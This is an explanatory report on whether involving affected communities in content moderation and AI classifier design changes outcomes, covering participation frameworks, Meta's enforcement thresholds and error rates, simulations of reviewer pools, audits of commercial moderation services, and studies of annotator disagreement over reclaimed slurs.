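# Does involving affected communities change how content moderation and AI systems behave?

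## What community involvement is and what would count as a change

Content moderation means deciding which posts may stay on an online platform, how widely they spread, and what happens to the accounts behind them. Platform companies do most of it themselves. AI developers make similar decisions about what a model should refuse to write. Both also ask outsiders for help by inviting comments on draft rules, convening panels of citizens, paying people to label examples, taking advice from civil society groups and, occasionally, letting users decide. According to *To be truly participative*, a guest post on the OECD's AI policy site, every major AI lab now conducts some form of public consultation.

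Participation, in this broad sense, is any process by which people outside the company contribute to a system's rules, data or decisions. Advocates often want to involve affected communities, meaning groups whose members suffer disproportionately when harmful content stays up or legitimate content is taken down. One group can suffer both, since the people who receive the most slurs may also lose the most posts for repeating them in protest. Advocates hope that involving such groups will improve the rules, reduce mistakes and make decisions easier to accept, but a process can achieve one of these effects without the others.

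### One post's route through a moderation system

Suppose a gay man receives an insult, posts a screenshot of it with the slur visible, and adds a line condemning it. The platform's rules forbid slurs but let people quote them to object, so the post should stay up. Whether it does depends on the whole moderation system: the written rules, the guidance for reviewers, the automated classifiers, human review and appeals.

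Moderation starts with a rule, and outsiders can try to influence it by commenting on a draft or by arguing for an exception, like the one for quoted slurs. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, says that its own experts write its policies and that it seeks feedback from regulators, external experts and the Oversight Board, a body that reviews Meta's moderation cases and recommends changes.

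A short rule cannot settle hard cases, so reviewers work from more detailed guidance. It might list the slurs in each language, or explain whether a screenshot with a one-line caption counts as condemnation. Groups that know how people use a word can correct the guidance, and such a correction may matter more than a new rule, because the guidance is what reviewers apply.

The next stage is the classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to estimate how likely a post is to break the rule. In the system Meta (2022) described, a model predicts whether a post is, say, hate speech, and separate enforcement software then decides whether to delete it, demote it or send it to a human team. The team's decisions become further training data. Outsiders take part as annotators, who label the examples developers use to train or test a classifier. If the annotators mark every post containing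 the slur as hateful, the classifier will give the screenshot a high score even if the written rule makes an exception for it.

A score has no effect until someone sets a threshold. Say the screenshot scores 0.86. A platform that removes everything above 0.80 will take it down even though the rules allow it, which is called over-enforcement, or a false positive. A platform with a threshold of 0.90 will leave it up, but will also leave up some real attacks that score 0.86. This is under-enforcement, or a false negative. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, acknowledged this tradeoff when he announced higher thresholds in January 2025, saying "we're going to catch less bad stuff".

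That change had large effects. Meta estimated in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that one to two in every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, when it was removing millions of items a day. It then raised thresholds, switched off some error-prone systems, required several layers of review in some cases, and by its own count halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March. Over the same months, the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, which Meta attributed partly to more sharing of such content and partly to the effort to reduce mistakes. Meta credits the drop in errors to audits, better signals and stricter settings, and does not mention consultation. Outsiders seldom get to discuss thresholds.

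Users have more say over what the system reviews. Since January 2025 Meta has relied more on user reports before acting on less severe violations, so those reports now carry more weight. In the European Union Meta also counts removals that follow reports from trusted flaggers, organisations with a recognised role in notifying platforms of illegal content. A report does not guarantee that a person will review the post. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*, relays a *Financial Times* report that by June 2026 large language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests, with a goal of 90% or more for some categories of violation by the end of the year.

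The last stage is the appeal. Meta says that people still make the final decision when someone appeals the loss of an account, but Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that the only route of appeal is often more AI. Both can be true if most appeals never reach the final stage. If the man with the screenshot wins his appeal, he gets one post back, but this doesn't help the next person who quotes the same slur unless the company uses the result to update its guidance, training data or threshold.

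An AI model has a similar chain of steps. Its developer writes principles, instructs the people who rate sample answers, trains the model on their ratings, and adjusts it after release. Outsiders can contribute to the principles or the ratings, but again, a change at one step may not affect the model's behaviour.

### Who takes part

People directly affected by a decision know things that others do not, such as which uses of a word are hostile and which are affectionate, or what happens offline after a threat. They may also have a special claim to be heard. The core values of the International Association for Public Participation (IAP2), as the State of Oregon reproduces them, include the belief that those affected by a decision have a right to be involved in making it. Companies, however, tend to speak of "the community" or "the public" as though it did not matter which outsiders they involved.

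A representative sample, drawn at random or matched to the population by traits such as age, sex and region, shows roughly what the public as a whole thinks. It is poorly suited to finding out what a small group experiences. If a minority makes up 10% of the population, a panel of 100 will contain about ten of its members, and a majority vote can overrule all of them on a rule that affects no one else on the panel.

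Self-selected volunteers may be numerous and well informed, and some will belong to the affected group, but nothing about the process ensures it. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) counted 510 submissions to a government consultation on AI policy in Australia, 326 in the United States and 73 in Colombia. Academics supplied 42 of the Colombian responses, and civil society organisations supplied three. Bondre, a writer at the Technical University of Munich's institute for ethics in AI, says AI projects have the same problem because educated, technically confident people are easier to reach, and organisers then present them as the wider community.

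Civil society groups usually speak on behalf of affected people. They can do this well because they have staff, institutional memory and some protection against retaliation, but the affected people are still involved only indirectly. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) therefore proposes that any record of participation should state who acted as an intermediary and who took part directly. Affected groups are also divided by age, gender and class, and the members who attend meetings may not share the problems of those who stay away.

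### How much power participants have

The standard account of community involvement comes from city planning. Sherry Arnstein, a former adviser on citizen participation to the US housing department, studied federal programmes for poor neighbourhoods in the 1960s. *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) ranks participation on eight rungs by how far citizens can determine the outcome. Arnstein called the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, non-participation, because officials use the process to "educate" or "cure" the people who attend. The next three, informing, consultation and placation, are degrees of tokenism. Citizens may hear, be heard and even advise, but officials keep the right to decide. Citizens begin to gain power at the sixth rung, partnership, where they negotiate and share decisions with officials. At the seventh, delegated power, they have the dominant say over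 a particular programme, and at the eighth, citizen control, they run it.

In one of her examples, an official at a meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, called for a show of hands on each part of a funding proposal that the residents had not helped to write, asking who was for a health clinic and who was against it. An observer compared this to asking who favours motherhood. In another example, by contrast, residents of Philadelphia threatened to protest against the city's application for federal money and won time to rewrite part of it. They ended up with five of the eleven seats on the policy committee and the power to hold up plans until the city had negotiated with them.

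The IAP2 spectrum serves a similar purpose for practitioners. The 2018 version has five levels, each with a promise to the public (IAP2, 2018). At "Inform", the organiser promises only to keep people informed. At "Consult", it also promises to listen to people, acknowledge their input and tell them how it influenced the decision. At "Involve", it promises that people's concerns will appear directly in the options. At "Collaborate", it promises to adopt advice "to the maximum extent possible", and at "Empower", it promises to implement whatever the public decides.

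| Form of participation | What participants do | Arnstein's ladder | IAP2 spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Apply a company's categories to examples | No fixed rung; low where the company alone sets the categories | No natural place, since labelling carries no promise about a decision |
| Consultation | Comment on a draft or a question | Consultation | Consult, or Involve if it continues throughout the process |
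| Advisory panel | Deliberate and recommend | Placation | Involve or Collaborate, depending on the promise |
| Binding vote | Decide the question put to them | Delegated power, for that question only | Empower |

The two schemes differ most on advisory panels. If a company takes nearly all of a panel's advice but keeps the final decision, IAP2 would call that collaboration and Arnstein would call it placation. This is partly because the schemes have different purposes. Arnstein wrote a critique, and regarded participation without a redistribution of power as an empty ritual. IAP2's Australasian branch treats different levels as legitimate for different goals, time frames and resources. As the Landscape Partnership points out, the IAP2 spectrum also describes participation only at its most constructive, so it has no category for broken promises. The spectrum may soon change. According to JPW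 Communications' *2026 IAP2 Spectrum updates* (2026), by a consultant involved in the revision, a working group recommended in July 2026 that "Inform" no longer count as a level, because one-way communication gives the public no influence.

Labelling fits neither scheme well because both measure authority, and annotators can have influence without it. A person who marks posts "hateful" or "not hateful" all day has no authority, yet those labels can change how a classifier treats millions of posts. Writers disagree about whether this work counts as participation. Mushkani says it does, while Bondre objects that companies relabel underpaid data work as community engagement. Arnstein noted that hiring poor residents could occur on any of her eight rungs, and could serve either to co-opt them or to draw on their knowledge. The same is true of hiring annotators.

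A position on Arnstein's ladder is a poor guide to effects. Arnstein described a consultation in Denver that changed the planners' decision. The planners had assumed that residents needed consumer education classes because local shopkeepers overcharged them. Residents explained that the shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the planners agreed to create credit institutions instead. Consultation does not guarantee that participants' views will affect the decision. A binding vote does, but only on the question that the organiser chose to ask.

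### Policy, errors and legitimacy

The most visible outcome is a change in policy, meaning new wording in a rule, in the guidance or in an AI developer's written principles. It is also the easiest to document, since anyone with both versions can compare them. A company's announcement that it will revise a rule counts as implementation only once the company has revised it. Even then, the classifier may still rely on labels made under the old rule.

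Errors are a separate outcome, and both their total number and their distribution across groups can change. Suppose majority speakers write 9,000 harmless posts and minority speakers write 1,000. A moderation system wrongly removes 90 of the majority posts and 100 of the minority posts. After the company retrains its classifier with labels from minority annotators, the system wrongly removes 140 majority posts and 50 minority posts, so the total stays at 190 while the distribution changes.

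| | Harmless posts | Wrongly removed before | Rate before | Wrongly removed after | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority speakers | 9,000 | 90 | 1.0% | 140 | 1.6% |
| Minority speakers | 1,000 | 100 | 10.0% | 50 | 5.0% |
| All | 10,000 | 190 | 1.9% | 190 | 1.9% |

The total number of harmless posts removed has not changed, but a minority speaker's risk of losing one has halved. It was ten times a majority speaker's risk and is now about three times. Whether this is an improvement depends on one's values, because saving fifty minority posts came with removing fifty more majority posts. Someone who cares only about the total will see no change. The total can also fall while minority speakers do worse. If 30 majority posts and 120 minority posts had been removed, the total would have dropped to 150, but minority speakers would have lost more posts than before. A full account would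 also include false negatives, since a system that spares more quoted slurs may also spare more sincere ones aimed at the same minority.

Published figures rarely allow such a comparison. Meta's main measure is enforcement precision, the percentage of removals that were correct, according to a company definition quoted by Social Media Today. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts average precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026. If the system in the example also removed 1,921 posts that did break the rules, its precision would be 91% both before and after the retraining. Meta has also put wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of all content. That number is much smaller for the same kind of mistake because the denominator is all content, most of which Meta never acted on. Neither figure measures the risk of wrongful removal for a particular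 group of speakers.

The risk seems uneven. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, pointed to reports that some of Meta's mistakes were heavily censoring LGBTQ+ content (EFF, 2025). *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) recounts that Meta employees told the *Guardian* that the company's AI systems struggle with nuance, particularly in languages other than English. Meta answered that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average. Both claims could be true, because systems that do well on average can still do poorly in particular languages. A dispute in Brazil's 2026 presidential election also concerned uneven errors. Wallace reports that Meta attributed restrictions on candidates' accounts to technical errors, and that the electoral prosecutor's office replied that the errors varied by candidate.

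Legitimacy, the remaining outcome, has two senses. Perceived legitimacy is how far people believe a decision-maker is entitled to decide, and researchers usually measure it with surveys. Public expectations of consultation are low to begin with. Aaronson and Moreno cite an OECD finding that only 32% of citizens in member countries think their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a public consultation. Normative legitimacy is whether the decision-maker is in fact entitled to decide. Judging that requires a principle rather than a survey, and principles conflict. A panel drawn from the targets of hate speech has a strong claim to shape the rule on it if those affected have a right to be involved, but a random sample of citizens has a better claim if every citizen should have an equal say. Perceived legitimacy may also rise with no obvious gain in normative legitimacy, as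 when people come to trust a company because of a process that changed nothing.

### When involvement has made a difference

Two questions help establish whether participation changed a decision: would the decision have differed without the input, and can anyone trace the change? Evidence on the first is usually indirect, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the input. Experimenters can get close by running the same system with and without the participants' contribution. Outside the laboratory, the best substitute is often a draft written before the input. For Philadelphia's application to the housing department, the answer to both questions is yes. The city's draft gave residents a weak advisory role, the residents wrote a replacement that gave them shared power, and the city submitted the replacement word for word.

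Colombia's consultation on its AI roadmap does much worse. The ministry took comments from 29 January to 6 February 2024 and released the final text on 12 February. It stated that citizens' feedback had improved the document, and later told the researchers that it had incorporated relevant contributions. Aaronson and Moreno found that the final version kept the draft's structure and content and did not highlight any changes that came from the consultation. Australia's consultation is harder to judge. The government took five months to respond and matched specific concerns to specific measures, including a temporary expert group to design guardrails for AI. Aaronson and Moreno decline to call any of the three governments responsive. That seems a little severe on Australia, where readers can at least trace measures back to submissions, though the government might have set up an expert group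 anyway.

Tracing is easier when the parties plan for it. Mushkani proposes a ledger that links each contribution to a specific change in a dataset, policy or model, along with a test that anyone can repeat on later versions. For the quoted slur, the company might run a few hundred posts by people condemning insults through the model before and after retraining, and again at every update. This would show whether the behaviour changed and whether the change lasted, but not whether the company had already planned the retraining. Simple before-and-after error counts are weaker evidence still, because they can change for reasons unrelated to participation. For example, Meta disclosed in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that a bug had more than doubled its false positives for a brief period in late 2025.

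A published summary of what participants said meets neither condition. It shows that someone received the comments and probably read them, but a company could publish the same summary whatever it decided, even if it had decided months earlier. Even at IAP2's "Consult" level, organisers are expected to explain how the input affected the decision. That explanation is still the organiser's own account, and it is useful mainly when outsiders can check it against documents.

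Consultation theatre is a process that collects input which could not have changed the decision. A consultation that changes nothing is not necessarily theatre, because the input may still have had a fair chance to affect the outcome. Suppose a group asks the platform to let its members use a reclaimed slur freely. The company tries the exception on a sample of posts, finds that reviewers cannot tell members from hostile outsiders, publishes the result and keeps the rule. The group did not get what it asked for, but the company tested the group's proposal before deciding and gave a reason that the group can dispute, perhaps by suggesting signals that reviewers had overlooked. Participants often want incompatible things, so an organiser who takes all of them seriously will still have to reject some requests.

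A company's reasons for rejecting comments can be pretexts, and a company that politely rejects every comment deserves suspicion. It is useful to check when the consultation began. Bondre describes consultations that begin only after the organisers have chosen the problem, the design and the technical approach. If the platform had already trained and released its classifier when it invited comments on the slur, the comments could not have changed that release, however carefully the company replied.

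## Simulations and labelling experiments that change who judges the content

Before-and-after error counts can change for reasons unrelated to participation. Researchers can avoid this problem by taking many people's recorded judgments of the same posts and calculating which posts would be removed if some people's judgments counted for more. No real post is affected, but everything except the weight given to each person's judgment stays the same.

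*Whose Judgments Count?* (Chen and Lee, 2026) uses judgments from 16,221 American respondents on 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and the message board 4chan. The judgments came from an earlier survey on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. Each comment had about five ratings. Respondents scored a comment's toxicity from 0 to 4, then said whether it should stay up or be removed, or chose "depends on the context". Chen and Lee counted only "should be removed" answers, 15% of the judgments, as demands for removal.

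### Who wants comments removed

Chen and Lee compared people who had judged the same comment, leaving out comments on which everyone agreed. Women had a 33% probability of wanting a comment removed, compared with 30% for men. The probability was 33% for lesbian, gay and bisexual (LGB) respondents and 31% for others. Asian, Black and Hispanic respondents were all more likely than White respondents to want a comment removed. Chen and Lee report 39% for Asian respondents, 35% for Black and 33% for Hispanic, but their regression coefficients are larger for Black respondents (0.465) than for Asian ones (0.289), so the Asian and Black percentages were probably swapped.

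People who wanted more comments removed did not always rate them as more toxic. Women rated the same comments very slightly less toxic than men did. Black and LGB respondents rated them about 0.3 points more toxic on the five-point scale, but as their toxicity ratings rose, their demand for removal rose more slowly than other people's.

### From a pool of judges to a decision

These differences look small, and their effect depends on how a system combines judgments. Suppose 60% of group A and 30% of group B would remove a comment. If 20% of the pool of judges belongs to A and the rest to B, the probability that one randomly chosen judge removes the comment is *p* = 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.36. If five judges vote independently and removal requires at least three votes, the probability becomes 10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

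| Share of the pool from group A | One random judge | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 80% | 0.54 | 0.57 |

Raising A's share of the pool from 20% to 80% increases the probability of removal by 18 percentage points under one judge and 32 under the vote. Voting magnifies the difference here because opinion in the pool is close to evenly split. When few people in either group want a comment removed, voting mostly protects it. If 30% of A and 10% of B wanted a comment removed, a single judge would remove it with probability 0.14 when A is 20% of the pool and 0.26 when A is 80%. A majority of five would remove it with probability 0.02 and 0.11, so the comment would survive 89% of the time even in the pool that is 80% A.

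Chen and Lee's main simulation uses the single-judge rule. In each run, they drew a team of 20 respondents, weighting the draw so that, for example, the share of women changed while age, race and education stayed close to the national profile. For each comment that at least one team member had rated, they picked one of those raters at random and used that person's recorded answer as the decision. They repeated this 2,000 times for each team composition.

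They then calculated how toxic the surviving comments were in the eyes of each group. Their measure, relative toxicity reduction, is the fall in a group's average toxicity rating divided by the average before moderation:

(average before − average among surviving comments) ÷ average before

Suppose a group rates five comments 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1, an average of 2. If the judge removes the comment rated 4, the average falls to 1.5, a reduction of 25%. If the judge removes a comment rated 1 instead, the average rises to 2.25, a reduction of −12.5%. A group therefore scores well when judges remove what its own members find toxic.

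### Who gains when the pool changes

As the male share of the pool of judges rose from 10% to 90%, the toxicity reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%. Men got the largest reduction when most judges were men. With few LGB judges, the reduction was about 10% for LGB users and about 18% for everyone else. The two groups got equal reductions only when LGB people made up roughly 40% of the pool. LGB people are 6% of the population in the national survey that Chen and Lee used as a benchmark.

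The single-judge results include no stated threshold for Black users. Their reduction was 5.4 points smaller than White users' when Black judges made up 10% of the pool and 6.0 points larger at 90%, so the two groups' reductions are equal at some share in between.

Chen and Lee also tried rules that combine several judges. Because each comment had only about five ratings, they had to estimate how the other respondents would have judged it. Under a majority vote of five judges, LGB users had to make up about 70% of the pool to get equal protection, and Black users about 60%. The pool's make-up mattered far more under a rule that removes a comment if any one of five judges objects. As the LGB share of the pool rose from 10% to 90%, LGB users went from 13.8 points less protected than other users to 18.6 points more protected. This rule also removes much more content, whatever the pool's make-up.

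To see what happens with more realistic teams, Chen and Lee matched the pool to four populations.

| Pool | Men | Black | Hispanic | LGB | Toxicity reduction by gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US general population | 44.6% | 15.1% | 13.9% | 6.0% | Women 17.5%, men 14.9% |
| Survey respondents with moderation experience | 52.4% | 14.0% | 2.2% | 21.8% | Women ahead by less |
| Survey respondents without it | 48.9% | 10.3% | 3.9% | 11.6% | Women ahead by less |
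| Reddit moderators | 75.6% | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Men 15.0%, women 12.1% |

A nationally representative pool helped women, but Black users had the smallest reduction of any racial group in all four pools, between 10.6% and 13.5%. The reduction was 9.3–11.4% for LGB users and 14–18% for others. A group this small has little influence in a representative pool, as on a representative panel.

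Hispanic users appeared to lose the most from the move away from a representative pool, falling from 26.6% to around 15%. This result is shaky because a supplementary table comparing decision rules shows them losing only 2.5 to 4.0 points under a single reviewer, and the data include only 462 Hispanic respondents.

The figures for small groups may also overstate the benefit of representation, because some judges were compared with their own ratings. Only 48% of the comments had a toxicity rating from any Black respondent, and only 12% had two or more, so when a Black judge decided a comment, the "Black" toxicity score for it was often that judge's own rating. The majority-of-five results are less affected, since most of those judges had not rated the comment, and they still show each group gaining from its own representation. But those results depend on estimated judgments, which reproduced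 only 69–81% of the observed differences between groups on the most toxic comments.

Chen and Lee suggest that judges notice harms that resemble their own experience and overlook others, which could explain why most pools of judges serve Black and LGB users poorly. Chen and Lee's regressions suggest another cause, which is that Black and LGB respondents may be less likely than others to want content removed when they rate it highly toxic. Judges from these groups would then sometimes leave up content that their own group finds toxic. A company that hired more of these judges would be following the group's wishes about removal, but might still score poorly on toxicity.

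### What the simulation leaves out

The respondents had no rulebook and said what they thought should happen, whereas platform reviewers are supposed to apply written rules. Clear rules might shrink the differences between reviewers or, if written from one group's point of view, apply that group's standard to everyone. Without a rule, decisions also can't be false positives or false negatives in the strict sense. Chen and Lee measured how well removals match each group's wishes, which is close to the distribution of under-enforcement but not the same thing.

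The judges never spoke to each other either. In a real panel, a gay member might explain to the other four why a seemingly mild comment is a threat, and change their votes. The calculation counts only that member's own vote, one in five. It is therefore a poor guide to panels that deliberate, and a better guide to labelling and user reports, where people usually judge alone.

The most serious omission is that Chen and Lee had no information on who wrote the comments. Removing a comment that a group finds toxic counts as a gain for the group, even if one of its members wrote it to expose an insult. The "toxicity reduction" for the man who posted the screenshot of a slur could improve because his own post was removed. Their results therefore cannot show whether the pool that best protects a group from abuse also deletes the group's own speech.

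### Harmless posts that classifiers flag

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) measured that risk directly in *Lost in Moderation*, an audit of five commercial services that score text for websites and apps. In 2024 they sent the services about five million queries, drawing on four public collections of posts that annotators had labelled as hateful or not. Two of these collections are HateXplain, which contains short posts with explicit language, and ToxiGen, which contains mostly machine-written statements that express hatred indirectly.

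| Service | HateXplain: harmless posts flagged | HateXplain: hateful posts missed | ToxiGen: harmless posts flagged | ToxiGen: hateful posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 44.2% | 20.0% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google Natural Language | 76.8% | 4.0% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft Azure | 61.2% | 10.3% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 41.1% | 8.9% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
| Perspective (Google's Jigsaw) | 42.3% | 20.6% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

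(OpenAI's last figure is doubtful. Hartmann and colleagues also report 70.3% accuracy for it on ToxiGen, which would imply that it missed about 54%.)

Every service flagged at least 40% of the harmless posts that contained slurs and the names of groups, and missed at least a third of the hateful posts that contained no such words. Each service therefore both over-enforced and under-enforced. Changing the threshold cannot fix both problems, although Hartmann and colleagues think poorly chosen thresholds caused some of the errors. Most posts on an ordinary platform contain neither such words nor hatred, so these error rates do not predict how much a site using the services would wrongly remove.

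The errors were also uneven. Google's service flagged 385 of the 400 statements about Jewish people in ToxiGen, half of which were harmless. In another test, the researchers replaced the word for a minority in a sentence with the word for the corresponding majority and compared the scores. Words for most minorities raised the score, and words for LGBTQIA+ people did so most consistently. "Gay" raised it by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, while "LGBTQ+" raised it by 0.05. Words for Latino people often lowered it, which may help explain why the services tended to miss hatred of that group.

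Two of the researchers then read 928 harmless posts that the services had flagged. Depending on the service, counter-speech (posts that challenge hatred) made up 6–9% of them, reclaimed slurs up to 10%, and dialect 1–7%. Neutral sentences that merely named a group made up 6–27%, and descriptive statements 9–35%. In this sample, plain statements about minorities were at least as big a problem as reclaimed slurs, which are usually the focus of debates about over-enforcement. The proportions would differ on a platform where people quote and reclaim slurs more often.

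Dialect can cause errors even without a slur. Hartmann and colleagues cite work by Sap and colleagues, who found that surface features of African-American English were more strongly associated with hate speech labels than features of what they called White-aligned English. A classifier that learns this association will treat a Black speaker's ordinary grammar as evidence of hate speech.

Large language models have since taken over some of this work, but the problem remains. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) reports that the model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of non-hateful statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about other groups. Eight of its 13 errors on statements about Black people involved reclaimed slurs. The gap in false positives mostly vanished when the researchers compared sentences that differed only in the group named. They attribute the gap to the make-up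 of the test, which includes reclaimed slurs for only some groups. That explanation is fair, but Black speakers do use these words and would still lose their posts. Among hateful statements that the models missed, gaps between groups remained even when the wording was the same.

The same tests included posts that, like the man's screenshot, quoted hate speech in order to challenge it. The model MiniMax misclassified 27 of these 173 posts. Its written explanations identified the words as quotations but still penalised them. The errors were spread evenly across groups in the test, but on a platform they would mostly affect the people with the most abuse to quote.

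Hartmann and colleagues recommend that providers recalibrate their systems together with marginalised communities and NGOs. Their audit gives good reason to think the systems need fixing, but they did not test whether involving those communities would fix them.

### How annotators' opinions enter a classifier

The most direct way to involve affected communities is through the labels used to train classifiers. Developers usually pay several people to label each post and treat the majority label as correct. If two out of three annotators think a reclaimed slur is hateful, the third person's opinion is discarded before training, so the classifier can't learn from it.

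The same majority labels are also used to test classifiers. If most annotators wrongly marked a reclaimed slur as hateful, a classifier that flags it will be scored as correct in an audit based on their labels. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines this problem in HateXplain, one of the datasets in the commercial audit. It tests three corrections applied after labelling, none of which recovered accuracy on the posts that annotators had disagreed about. The paper concludes that representation has to come at the annotation stage, but its experiments show only that those three corrections failed.

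Who the annotators are can affect both the labels and the models trained on them. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, review several earlier studies. Al Kuwatly and colleagues trained models on labels from different sets of annotators and found that performance varied with the annotators' first language, age and education. Waseem found that amateurs labelled more text as hate speech than experts did, even after both had training. Santy and colleagues found that datasets and models agreed disproportionately with White, Western, college-educated annotators.

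Comparing only the average scores of annotator groups can miss differences in how they judge content. For a hate speech dataset from the University of California, Berkeley, *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) reports mean scores of 0.07 for White annotators and 0.03 for non-White annotators, on a scale where individual scores typically varied by more than two points. But the two groups differed in which features of a comment were associated with a high score.

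Demographic labels nevertheless predict a person's opinions only roughly. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, trained a language model to predict the ratings of 2,614 annotators on five subjective tasks, including offensiveness and politeness. Giving the model an annotator's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions a little. Giving it an identification number, so that it could learn each person's rating habits, improved them much more, and adding the demographic details to the number made almost no further difference. For annotators who were not in the training data, the demographic details did not improve predictions. They had helped mainly when someone's combination of traits was unique and so identified that person.

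This challenges the assumption that a few Black annotators can supply "the Black view", but it does not show that group membership is irrelevant to hate speech. Most of the five tasks were unrelated to the annotators' own identities, and Orlikowski and colleagues note that effects seem strongest when the two are related, as when LGBTQ people judge homophobic content. Groups can also differ on average even if group membership does little to predict one person's judgments.

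Members of the same community disagree about reclaimed slurs. Chance and colleagues asked 21 people from Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities to judge 300 posts, each containing a slur that their own community has reclaimed. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected from random labelling), was 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.21 for the b-word. Some of the disagreement reflects missing context. For example, one annotator took a post to be about Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense. The annotators, six to nine per word, were informed volunteers recruited through networks of AI researchers, not a representative sample of their communities. Still, if people this similar disagree, a larger and more varied group probably would too.

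The annotators broadly thought that the author's identity mattered, but a classifier usually lacks that information. For posts with the n-word, the share of annotators who wanted a post reported differed from Perspective's score by an average of 0.14 when they imagined an author who was not Black, and by 0.42 when they imagined a Black author. In effect, Perspective scored these posts as if every author were an outsider. For the f-word the two gaps were almost equal, at 0.30 and 0.31, and for the b-word Perspective's scores were slightly closer to the annotators' judgments about insiders. More labels from Black annotators would help little here if the classifier still had to give identical words the same score whoever wrote them.

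### Letting the developer choose a jury

One response to disagreement among annotators is to keep each person's labels separate and decide later whose should count. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known early version of this approach. It used the same survey that Chen and Lee later analysed, so the two studies are not independent evidence about what different groups think.

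Their system learns to predict how each annotator would rate a new comment from the text, the annotator's past ratings and the annotator's demographic groups. A developer then specifies a jury of twelve, such as six women and six men divided evenly among four racial groups. The software draws annotators who fit the description, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this 100 times and takes the median jury's verdict. The developer can change the jury for different topics, for instance by including more women for comments about women, and can see what change in the jury would reverse a decision.

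An ordinary classifier's predictions for individual annotators were off by an average of 0.90 on the scale from 0 to 4, with a larger error for Black annotators (1.12) than for White ones (0.87). With the jury system, the average error was 0.61 overall, 0.65 for Black annotators and 0.60 for White ones. A version that used only annotators' group membership had an average error of 0.81, so group membership accounted for about a third of the improvement and individual habits for the rest. This fits well with what Orlikowski and colleagues found three years later.

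Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators from sites such as Reddit and Discord to design juries for an imaginary platform, and could analyse 16 of them. The proportion of non-White people on the juries was 2.9 times that among the original dataset's annotators, and the proportion of non-binary people was 31.5 times as high. On average, the juries' decisions differed from an ordinary classifier's in 13.6% of cases, mostly on comments that had divided the annotators.

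Changing one decision in seven is substantial, but nobody can say how many of the changes were corrections, because the method is meant for questions that have no agreed right answer. The annotators had no say in how the system used their predicted opinions. The moderators chose the juries, and a developer could just as easily choose one that excluded the people a comment attacks. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge this and propose that organisations publish the composition of their juries. They also warn that a company could use a jury to avoid responsibility for its own policies.

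### Training on the labels of targeted groups

A simpler method is to train an ordinary classifier on labels from the people the posts are about. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) recruited 828 annotators in the United States and collected about 40,000 ratings of 6,822 posts about eight groups. Three annotators from the group each post was about (the in-group) and three from outside it (the out-group) rated how toxic the post would be to that group. The posts came from ToxiGen, and a language model had written surrounding conversations for many of them, so the material differs somewhat from real social media.

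Annotators from the group a post was about disagreed with outsiders on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders more often saw harm where insiders saw none, especially in posts about women, LGBTQ+ people, Jewish people and Black people. But they more often missed harm that Asian annotators saw in posts about Asian people. Chen and Lee's Black and LGB respondents, by contrast, gave higher toxicity ratings than others, but they were rating comments on all subjects. The annotators here were judging posts about their own group, where they may be better at telling an attack from a clumsy remark. Involving affected people could therefore lead to more removals in one setting and fewer in another.

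Suvarna and colleagues then trained a small open model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, on the in-group labels and tested it on 669 posts not used in training. The table shows error rates calculated from their accuracy figures, with the in-group's label counted as correct.

| Group the post concerns | OpenAI Moderation | LLaMA before training | LLaMA trained on in-group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 30.0% | 33.3% | 22.2% |
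| Black | 46.5% | 40.8% | 28.2% |
| Jewish | 40.5% | 36.9% | 32.1% |
| Latino | 36.8% | 42.6% | 32.4% |
| LGBTQ+ | 31.8% | 47.0% | 28.8% |
| Mexican | 43.7% | 32.2% | 20.7% |
| Muslim | 35.4% | 32.3% | 25.0% |
| Women | 26.2% | 28.0% | 15.0% |
| Average | 36.4% | 35.7% | 24.8% |

Errors fell for every group, most of all for posts about LGBTQ+ people. Suvarna and colleagues also trained the same model on out-group labels, which gave an average error of 27.7%, and on both sets of labels combined by majority vote, which gave 25.1%. About eight of the eleven points of improvement therefore came from training on human labels of these posts, whoever supplied them. Using in-group labels instead of out-group labels lowered the error by another three points, or roughly 19 posts out of 669. In-group labels did better than the combined set by only 0.3 points, or about two posts, which could easily be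 chance.

Even the three-point gain came on a test that favoured the model trained on in-group labels, because in-group labels also served as the right answers. That is the correct test if people from the targeted group should decide what is toxic to it. Someone who thinks the wider public should decide would have used different answers, and the model trained on in-group labels might then have scored lower than the model it was compared with.

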